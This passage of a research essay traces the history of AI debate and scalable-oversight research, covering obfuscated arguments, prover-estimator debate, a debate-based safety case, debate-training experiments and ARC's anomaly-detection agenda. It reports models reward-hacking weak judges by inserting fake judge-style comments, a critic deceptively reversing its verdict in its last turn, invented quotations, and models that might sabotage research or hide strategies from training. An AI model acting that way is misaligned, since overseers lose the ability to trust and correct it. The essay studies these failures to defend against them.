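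In July 2023 OpenAI gave this plan to a new Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power and set a four-year deadline. Part of the team's job was to study how models trained on tasks people can supervise would behave on tasks people can't. This brought the work back towards ELK, where a reporter trained on easy scenes has to answer honestly about hard ones.

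In May 2024, Leike left within hours of Sutskever (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after forming it.

The team's work on criticism still appeared that summer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by its scalable oversight group, describes CriticGPT, a model that looks for mistakes in code. CriticGPT found substantially more of the bugs that people had deliberately inserted than paid human reviewers did. Evaluators preferred criticisms written by models to those written by people more than 80% of the time. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people alone, and they raised fewer trivial or imaginary problems than the model did by itself. Because someone always knew where the inserted bugs were, that test could not show whether a critic would reveal something that no person knew.

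## Why other researchers kept working on debate

Irving knew about obfuscated arguments as early as anyone and kept working on debate. He had hired Barnes at OpenAI and commented on drafts of the write-up that described the problem. After OpenAI he led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2026 he co-founded Resolution, an alignment research non-profit.

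He stayed with debate even though he thought the problem was unsolved. In June 2026 he described Barnes's experiments to 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast about global problems, and added, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### Writing out the whole argument

Obfuscated arguments exploit recursion, in which the debaters split a claim into parts, then split one of those parts again. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which has no recursion. One AI writes out every step of its work, including its prediction of what a person would say wherever the work depends on human judgment. The other AI points to a step it thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step.

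If a model drafts a contract this way, a person reads a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract is. The honest AI needs little more computation than it would to do the task alone, on the order of T log T steps for a task of T steps, even if the dishonest AI uses far more. The researchers extended the result to human judgments that vary at random and checked that version's main theorem with Lean, a program for verifying proofs.

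The honest AI can always find the error because every step is written down and is small enough to check. But this requires someone to be able to write down the whole argument, which is close to the limit Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that would take about as long to write out as the data itself.

In 2024 Brown-Cohen and Irving tried to bring recursion back. They let the AIs consult learned shortcuts, each of which could in principle be expanded into steps that a person can judge. If a task uses 1,000 shortcuts and each expands into 1,000 steps, the full argument has a million steps, but a debate that expands only one shortcut needs about 2,000. The saving disappears if the shortcuts have no answer to some questions, because a dishonest AI can then make up answers and obfuscate as before.

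The researchers considered letting the opponent test whether the dishonest AI can answer such questions. In the factoring example, the opponent multiplies two primes of its own choosing and gives the product to a fresh copy of the dishonest AI. If the copy falsely claims that a range contains no factor, the opponent can reveal one. The researchers themselves found a counterexample: for some puzzles built on cryptographic functions, inventing a puzzle together with its answer is as hard as solving one. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say it didn't know. In reply, the researchers admitted that they could not make this protocol work and promised a better one.

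### A debate about probabilities

The better protocol appeared in June 2025. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer required the second debater to find the flaw. Bob, the "estimator", only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the "prover", has to show that his probabilities are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

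1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the protocol works out what this implies for the claim above. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
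5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Alice's reward in each round is

$$\text{reward}_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\, (z_k - \hat{p}_k)$$

Here k counts the rounds down to zero, and $\hat{p}_k$ is Bob's earlier probability for the claim. The value $z_k$ is 1 if the draw makes the claim true and 0 if the draw makes it false. Alice's verdict, $a_k$, is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number ρ sets how fragile an argument may be, and each round counts ρ times as much as the one before. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

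Suppose Bob gave a claim 80% and Alice says that is too high. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 50%, she gains 0.3 times the weight of the round on average. If they imply 90%, she loses 0.1 times that weight on average. She can also win a small prize at the start, and her chance of winning it rises with the probability Bob gives to her answer.

Suppose Alice obfuscates. Her argument has ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false and still be certain that the whole argument fails. Alice needs a subclaim about which he is badly wrong, but she will probably pick a true one, where his 90% estimate that it is true is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way again, his next error is about one point. She earns almost nothing, because hiding the flaw from Bob helps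 her only if she can find it herself.

### What the proof needs

The proof has two parts. The part called soundness limits what a dishonest Alice can win. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] \le \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim and η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. The proof constructs this Bob by playing Alice against herself and adjusting his probabilities until she can't tell them from the truth. His cost grows with $2^{3q}$, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

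Bob also has to be able to use whatever Alice knows, as he could if both were copies of one model. In the LessWrong discussion of the protocol, one of its defenders accepted that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob could not counter.

The other part, completeness, guarantees an honest Alice at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ against any Bob. If Bob starts with a false estimate, either his later probabilities return to the truth or the final human judgment contradicts them. Alice gains when this happens, and the gain outweighs her earlier losses because later rounds count for more. The guarantee holds only if she can answer every subclaim that could come up and her argument is stable.

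An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study could be enough to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right is more fragile. If one randomly chosen step is false, each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 10.

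With three splits, Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Bob's error has to be smaller than this payoff for the scores to separate honest from dishonest play, so fragile arguments make his job much harder. The researchers claim that the method takes less work than checking the entire argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

If an honest Alice has only fragile arguments, she loses, and the protocol gives no useful answer, though it doesn't reward a false one either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. They also showed that a majority vote over enough independent evidence gives a stable argument, but not that most questions have such evidence.

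The main theorem was wrong in the first version, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability, and became co-authors of a revision dated July 2026. Another theoretical paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), studies protocols with a single AI prover and no opponent.

### Barnes's objection

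In her reply to the announcement, Barnes said she was impressed that anyone had formalised the problem well enough to prove things about it, but she did not think the result should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the title a bit misleading.

Someone asked in reply whether Barnes had already known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, or whether she thought the Bob in the proof needed too much computation to matter in practice. In the first case, they said, the result should still be news to most people who knew of the problem. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. The original write-up had been about how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and had never ruled out that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.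 She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that write-up.

She is right about the examples. An honest debater with a long, fragile argument about an iceberg still loses under the new rules, although the reason is now precise. But besides having judges ignore suspicious arguments, the protocol gives Alice a reason to look for a sturdier one. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

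Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One was that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters usually have a compact, stable alternative. She thought it was easy to find cases where honest debaters have no such alternative, such as translation, but that these cases might be uncommon. The other hope was a protocol that could recognise when debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. For example, a mathematician defending a primality test can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is sound, even though the full proof is long and fragile. Barnes added that even this protocol would not solve ELK, since a model may know things that it cannot support with an argument a person could understand.

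The two sides largely agreed on what to do next. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply and reach the right answer very reliably. She objected to studies that aim only for a statistically significant gain over a baseline, because they need many cheap, shallow examples. A supporter of the protocol agreed that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

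### A safety case that depends on unfinished research

A month before the protocol appeared, AISI researchers had described how a company might use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-authored, outlined a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in its example does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results. One copy advises the developers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

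The company would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in only a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps that fraction small after deployment.
- In this setting, errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if the model deliberately avoids trying some successful strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out. They also assumed that the debate protocol prevents obfuscated arguments and that human judges are reliable enough on the questions they have to settle. They limited the system to AI research partly because they expected less systematic bias there. But a defender of prover-estimator debate cited automated safety research as a case where bias is likely,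 because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind, and they wrote their sketch to identify the missing research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Most of the argument in Buhl and colleagues' sketch concerns how training shapes the system before deployment.

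### Training models to debate

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 mostly tested whether debate helps a judge who cannot see a text that the debaters can. In 2022 debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023 human judges reached about 84% accuracy with human debaters, roughly ten percentage points higher than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, according to the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The speaker set aside questions whose full argument is too complex for any human judge. Anthropic (2023) let debates end undecided when neither side made a convincing case, partly to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2024 *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. Other experiments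 with models that year gave mixed results when judges could see the same material as the debaters.

More recent experiments use debate for its original purpose, training a model to give better answers. In a research update from July 2026, Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. One copy proposed a solution and another criticised it, while a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to accept the solution. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended up between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained on the correct answers.

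The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In debates with four turns, it would first agree that the solution was correct, then say it was wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps the judge was rejecting many more correct solutions, yet the proposer kept improving, apparently because correct solutions were still more likely to be accepted than incorrect ones. The researchers cautioned against reading too much into the gain, since the curves came from a single random seed and they had worked harder on the debate prompts than on those for the comparison.

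A Google DeepMind team that included Rohin Shah obtained a more encouraging result in August. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. One debater, Alice, proposed a solution, and the other, Bob, criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder.

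| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees Alice's solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers, with no judge | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or Bob's. Less than a third of the way through training, she was doing this in about 90% of solutions. Her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers couldn't see this happening and wouldn't know when to stop training.

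The result depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Telling Bob to be honest had no lasting effect, because training rewarded him only when Alice lost. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations, though a rebuttal from Alice partly made up for the judge's weakness.

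Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic. In 2026 work that they cite, adding rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate was better than a single adviser only when the judge's ability was above a certain level.

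Weak AI judges may also be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers evidence for this and proposes using several judges, but still describes judge exploitation as an open problem.

None of these training experiments tests Barnes's problem directly. The debates end after a few turns, and none breaks a claim into a tree of subclaims where a debater could hide an error. Guan and Hou describe *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end test of a prover-estimator game with trained language models, and the title reports a failure. But the estimator in their abstract evaluates competing provers rather than being one of the two debaters, as it is in the 2025 protocol, so it is unclear how much the failure counts against that protocol.

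### The same result, a new problem and a new protocol

Christiano and Irving both accepted that obfuscated arguments defeat recursive debate in its original form, and both responded with theoretical work. Christiano worked on eliciting knowledge that a model may be unable to justify to anyone, while Irving looked for rules that would let debate still handle the arguments that models can justify.

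Their different standards of proof explain much of this. Irving's soundness theorem covers every strategy available to Alice, so it is as much a worst-case claim as anything Christiano asked for, but the two differed over cases a method can't handle. Irving and his co-authors exclude fragile arguments by assumption, accept that the protocol will sometimes give no answer, and leave how often that happens to be measured in experiments. Under Christiano's rule, one such case would be enough to reject the method, because a method that gives no answer is not competitive.

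In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues are also willing to accept a known gap if other evidence can cover it. They suggest combining several independent arguments, each of which may have flaws. They consider only settings where a few mistakes do little harm, but they took that idea from Christiano, so they don't differ from him on this point.

Differences in skill explain less of the choice to keep working on debate. Irving had a doctorate in computer science and had co-led work at Google Brain on proving theorems with neural networks, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. Like Christiano, he could have worked on either a new protocol or ELK. Irving's collaborators may have influenced the form of his answer, because the proof that Bob can keep up with Alice uses specialised methods from optimisation and complexity theory.

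Irving kept working on debate as he moved from a company to a government institute and then to a non-profit, so his employers don't explain his persistence. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said he joined the government partly because coordination needed more work, a reason that has little to do with debate. His employers did affect what kind of work was possible. DeepMind could train a Gemini model through many rounds of debate, and a government institute had reason to ask what evidence a company should present before using such a system.

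Barnes stopped working on debate after finding the problem, but not because she had adopted Christiano's rule. In 2025 she was still excited about experiments to make debate work in practice, though less excited about pure theory.

The two lines of work have since moved closer together. Resolution plans to study debate alongside learning theory and methods for understanding what models know, and its founders welcomed the growth of ARC. They wrote that they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed.

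## How far published criticism has moved other research programs

Christiano's program is a single case, so it can't show how much criticism of a whole research agenda usually accomplishes. Holden Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, is a useful comparison. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to the institute's central aim, and its leaders replied at length.

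### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky knew the institute well for an outsider. He had told GiveWell's readers that he didn't consider it a strong choice for donors (GiveWell 2010), and then interviewed its staff about all their activities (Karnofsky 2011). He had also read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality.

The Singularity Institute wanted to develop "Friendliness theory", an account of how to give a very powerful AI goals that are good for people. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) argued that relying on such a theory would be extremely dangerous. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, because nobody could test it by experiment first. He quoted Wei Dai's warning that cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or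 to rest on a wrong definition of security.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool only explains it and its likely results. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected that even a very capable AI could run as a tool and help people design a safe agent. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

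He also complained that the organisation had few impressive endorsements and few ways to test its own performance, that its staff spent much of their time on things other than AI theory, and that it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, read a draft of Holden Karnofsky's post and accepted most of the organisational complaints. Under the post, he listed improvements that included a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, and several people checking the bank accounts. But the institute had made these changes between September 2011 and May 2012, when the post was published. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) repeated that he had been working on the problems before Karnofsky published.

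Muehlhauser credited ordinary management advice. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky credited the donors who kept the institute going until it found someone who could run it. Karnofsky may still have had some influence, because he had raised the lack of endorsements and of feedback in his 2011 interview. But neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky mentioned that interview as a cause, and Muehlhauser had seen the disorder for himself as an intern that April.

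Most clearly, the criticism got the institute to explain itself. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had never clearly answered in writing even the objections he thought were wrong, including the objection about tools. One reader thanked Karnofsky for prompting what seemed to be the institute's only substantial public statement on LessWrong.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for a "rare gift" but rejected his proposal. He argued that a tool has to choose which explanation to show, and that this choice can also go wrong. He adapted a reader's example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the person will certainly die soon, and the person commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

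Yudkowsky also wrote that he would assemble mostly the same team to build a tool as to build an agent. Either kind of AI needs a model of the world and a way to locate the user in it, and someone has to see how the mathematics could go wrong. So even if Karnofsky had won the argument, the institute would have had little reason to change its plans.

The institute changed direction in 2013, but not as Karnofsky had recommended. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it sold its annual conference, took its present name, and moved from public outreach towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. Its activities now matched its goals more closely, but it was putting more effort into the theory Karnofsky considered dangerous or irrelevant. Muehlhauser had explained in his 2012 reply that outreach came first only because the institute had lacked the money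 and people for a research team. In *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)* (2013), he said that the core mission remained the same, and gave confusion with Singularity University, which had bought the conference, as a reason for the new name.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky was still planning to write up open problems in Friendly AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Years later, MIRI announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. By then Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development, which was very different from anything Karnofsky had proposed in 2012.

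Karnofsky's own views moved further than the institute's. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had assumed AI experts had good reasons not to worry about the risk from AI, perhaps including the distinction between tools and agents. After getting to know the field, he concluded that there was no established group of experts on the risk. He became an advocate of funding work on it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation he helped to lead. According to an EA Forum wiki entry edited by Leo (2022), Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI had reached almost $15 million by June 2022. Karnofsky may not have come to accept Friendliness theory, but his criticism clearly did not lead to a lasting loss of funds for MIRI.

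### Matolcsi and the Alignment Research Center

David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025. After he left, he criticised ARC in three posts about the obstacles he saw.

After the ELK report, ARC began looking for a way to detect a stolen diamond without training an honest reporter. It hoped to explain why a model's actions normally make the diamond appear on camera, and check whether the same explanation applies to a new action. If the diamond appears for a different reason, such as a tampered camera, the system raises an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. A related plan, low probability estimation, would use explanations to estimate how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. Both plans need explanations that a computer can use, even if people can't read them.

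ARC calls these heuristic explanations, because they give good reasons to expect something without proving it. Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two places later is prime, about one number in (ln n)² would start a pair, or roughly one in 190 near a million. Correcting for facts such as both numbers having to be odd changes this figure, but the expected number of pairs still grows without limit. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but most mathematicians find this argument convincing.

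ARC conjectured that every surprising mathematical statement has such an explanation, and that the explanation need not be much longer than the statement. A neural network is also a mathematical object, so ARC hoped to train an explanation of its behaviour alongside the network.

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubted that ARC could say what an explanation of a model's behavior has to cover. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of the history of the world, but within the model this is just a fact learned from the training data, which he called an empirical regularity. If an explanation can include that regularity as a basic fact, it might also include as a basic fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. A deceptive model could behave that way during testing, and the explanation would not reveal the deception.

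ARC wanted a scoring rule that would direct the search's limited computing power to the parts of the model's behaviour that mattered most, rather than a fixed line between the two cases. Matolcsi thought the same difficulty would arise in choosing the scoring rule. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity explains both. If the rule rewards finding that connection, the search may run out of computing power rediscovering Newton's theory before it finds any deception. If the rule doesn't reward deeper explanations, the search may never look for the motive behind the model's good behaviour.

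One defender replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule, but it learns to do both. The answer was that ordinary training only has to make the model perform well, whereas the search for explanations also has to uncover scheming reliably, even when that doesn't improve performance. It has to do this without spending effort on other things that don't affect performance.

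Explanations that refer to goals posed a second difficulty. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. In the same way, one could explain the diamond's appearance on camera by saying that a competent AI wants the camera to show it. That explanation would be equally true whether the AI was guarding the diamond or tampering with the camera, so it could not reveal a theft.

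ARC had supported Matolcsi in writing the posts and recommended them on its blog, though much of their content was negative. One of its researchers replied that ARC's best prospect was to develop a theory of heuristic explanations good enough to apply to neural networks, which would probably be useful even if the larger plan changed. Matolcsi asked how ARC could do that without first dealing with empirical regularities.

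The researcher discussed this with others and found only one possible exception, in which the set of inputs and the catastrophe were both defined mathematically. They didn't find it compelling, partly because any realistic model learns from real data. The researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" and that ARC should work on the two problems in parallel to some extent, but still expected empirical regularities to be easier to handle once the theory was further along.

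By 2026, ARC's plan had changed more than this concession suggests. A researcher who had returned to ARC commented on Matolcsi's post that ARC no longer treated some logical facts as beyond explanation. In chess, for example, ARC had earlier considered accepting as a basic fact that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now wanted to calculate from a model's workings how much losing the queen reduces the model's chance of winning against a particular opponent. This estimate should be more accurate than one from playing a number of games. Only facts about data from the outside world would count as empirical regularities.

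The new plan also dropped the idea of finding a separate explanation for each behaviour that matters. It uses a family of estimators, written

$$G_m(X \mid \pi)$$

where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation, and m is the amount of computation available. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hoped to learn a single explanation of about the same size, which would help with typical questions about that network. Unimportant details would not have to go into π, because the estimator could work them out when someone asked about them. A very specific question might still need some extra information.

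The returning researcher thought this removed most of Matolcsi's problem of dividing limited effort, though ARC would still have to decide which facts about the outside world to model. The comment attributed the change to progress in ARC's own thinking and did not credit Matolcsi's posts. It also acknowledged that the new plan was more ambitious and moved much of the difficulty to an earlier stage. ARC could no longer blame messy data if it failed to explain a network playing a game with fixed rules.

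### Rebuttals and failed replications in science

Both organisations paid close attention to their critics. Studies of ordinary science suggest that published criticism usually has less effect on readers. Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011), in *Do rebuttals affect future science?*, examined seven prominent papers, mainly from fisheries research, that had drawn published rebuttals. They counted citations and scored later papers on how far they agreed with the originals.

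Other researchers cited the original papers 17 times as often as the rebuttals, and the rebuttals had no detectable effect on the originals' yearly citations. About 95% of papers that cited an original without its rebuttal accepted the original's main claim. Papers that cited the rebuttal were neutral on average, although 8% took the rebuttal to agree with the paper it criticised.

*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke et al., 2021) examined how researchers cited four well-known psychology findings after large multi-laboratory replications failed to reproduce them. It classified citations of the original studies as favourable or unfavourable. After the replications, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most papers that cited an original study did not mention the replication. Of those that cited both and still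 treated the original favourably, only about half gave a reason.

These studies measure whether readers keep citing the criticised work, not what the criticised researchers do next. A scientist might abandon a line of work after a rebuttal while others go on citing the original paper for years. Criticism can also be popular with readers without changing the research. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, his 2012 critique became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, yet the institute kept its research aims. Citations of the 2018 debate paper would be equally poor evidence of whether Christiano and Irving still believed in its method. The studies also use small samples of prominent disputes, in which readers were more likely than usual to have heard of the criticism.

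### Access, precision and a different plan

Proponents found it harder to treat a criticism as a misunderstanding when the critic had close access to the work. Karnofsky used only public information, and Muehlhauser could answer that Karnofsky had misread what a Friendly AI team would do. The institute had worked out many of its arguments in conversation and never published them. Matolcsi had taken part in similar conversations at ARC, and his main objection came from questions his colleagues kept postponing. He is therefore an insider by the definition used for Christiano's critics, so ARC's concession to him is weak evidence of how it would respond to an outsider.

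Matolcsi worked at ARC full-time and volunteered soon after joining to write about its plans, but in more than a year he never managed to describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood the whole agenda best. An outsider who relied on ARC's few public explanations would have had even less chance.

The precision of a criticism probably mattered more. Karnofsky's complaints about accounts and planning concerned faults that anyone could check, and Muehlhauser accepted them readily. Karnofsky's probabilities above 90% expressed his view of the whole enterprise, and Yudkowsky could reject them without giving up any particular claim. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had no tightly argued case, which he blamed on the vagueness of the institute's arguments. Matolcsi's question was narrow enough that an ARC researcher could look for an exception, and the researcher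 reported finding no good one. In the 2018 exchange over amplification, Christiano likewise conceded more to Wei Dai's narrow point about lost skills than to Yudkowsky's broader doubts.

A research program can accept a precise objection and still not know what to do instead. The Singularity Institute could fix its management with standard advice, such as the beginner's guide to running non-profits that Muehlhauser recommended. No such guide existed for its research, and Yudkowsky thought the alternative Karnofsky proposed would need nearly the same work. ARC could accept Matolcsi's point in 2025 and still carry on. As he understood them, its researchers gave the full plan only a 10–20% chance of success and thought that was enough to justify the effort. ARC revised the parts he had criticised only when it had another version of the plan to replace them.
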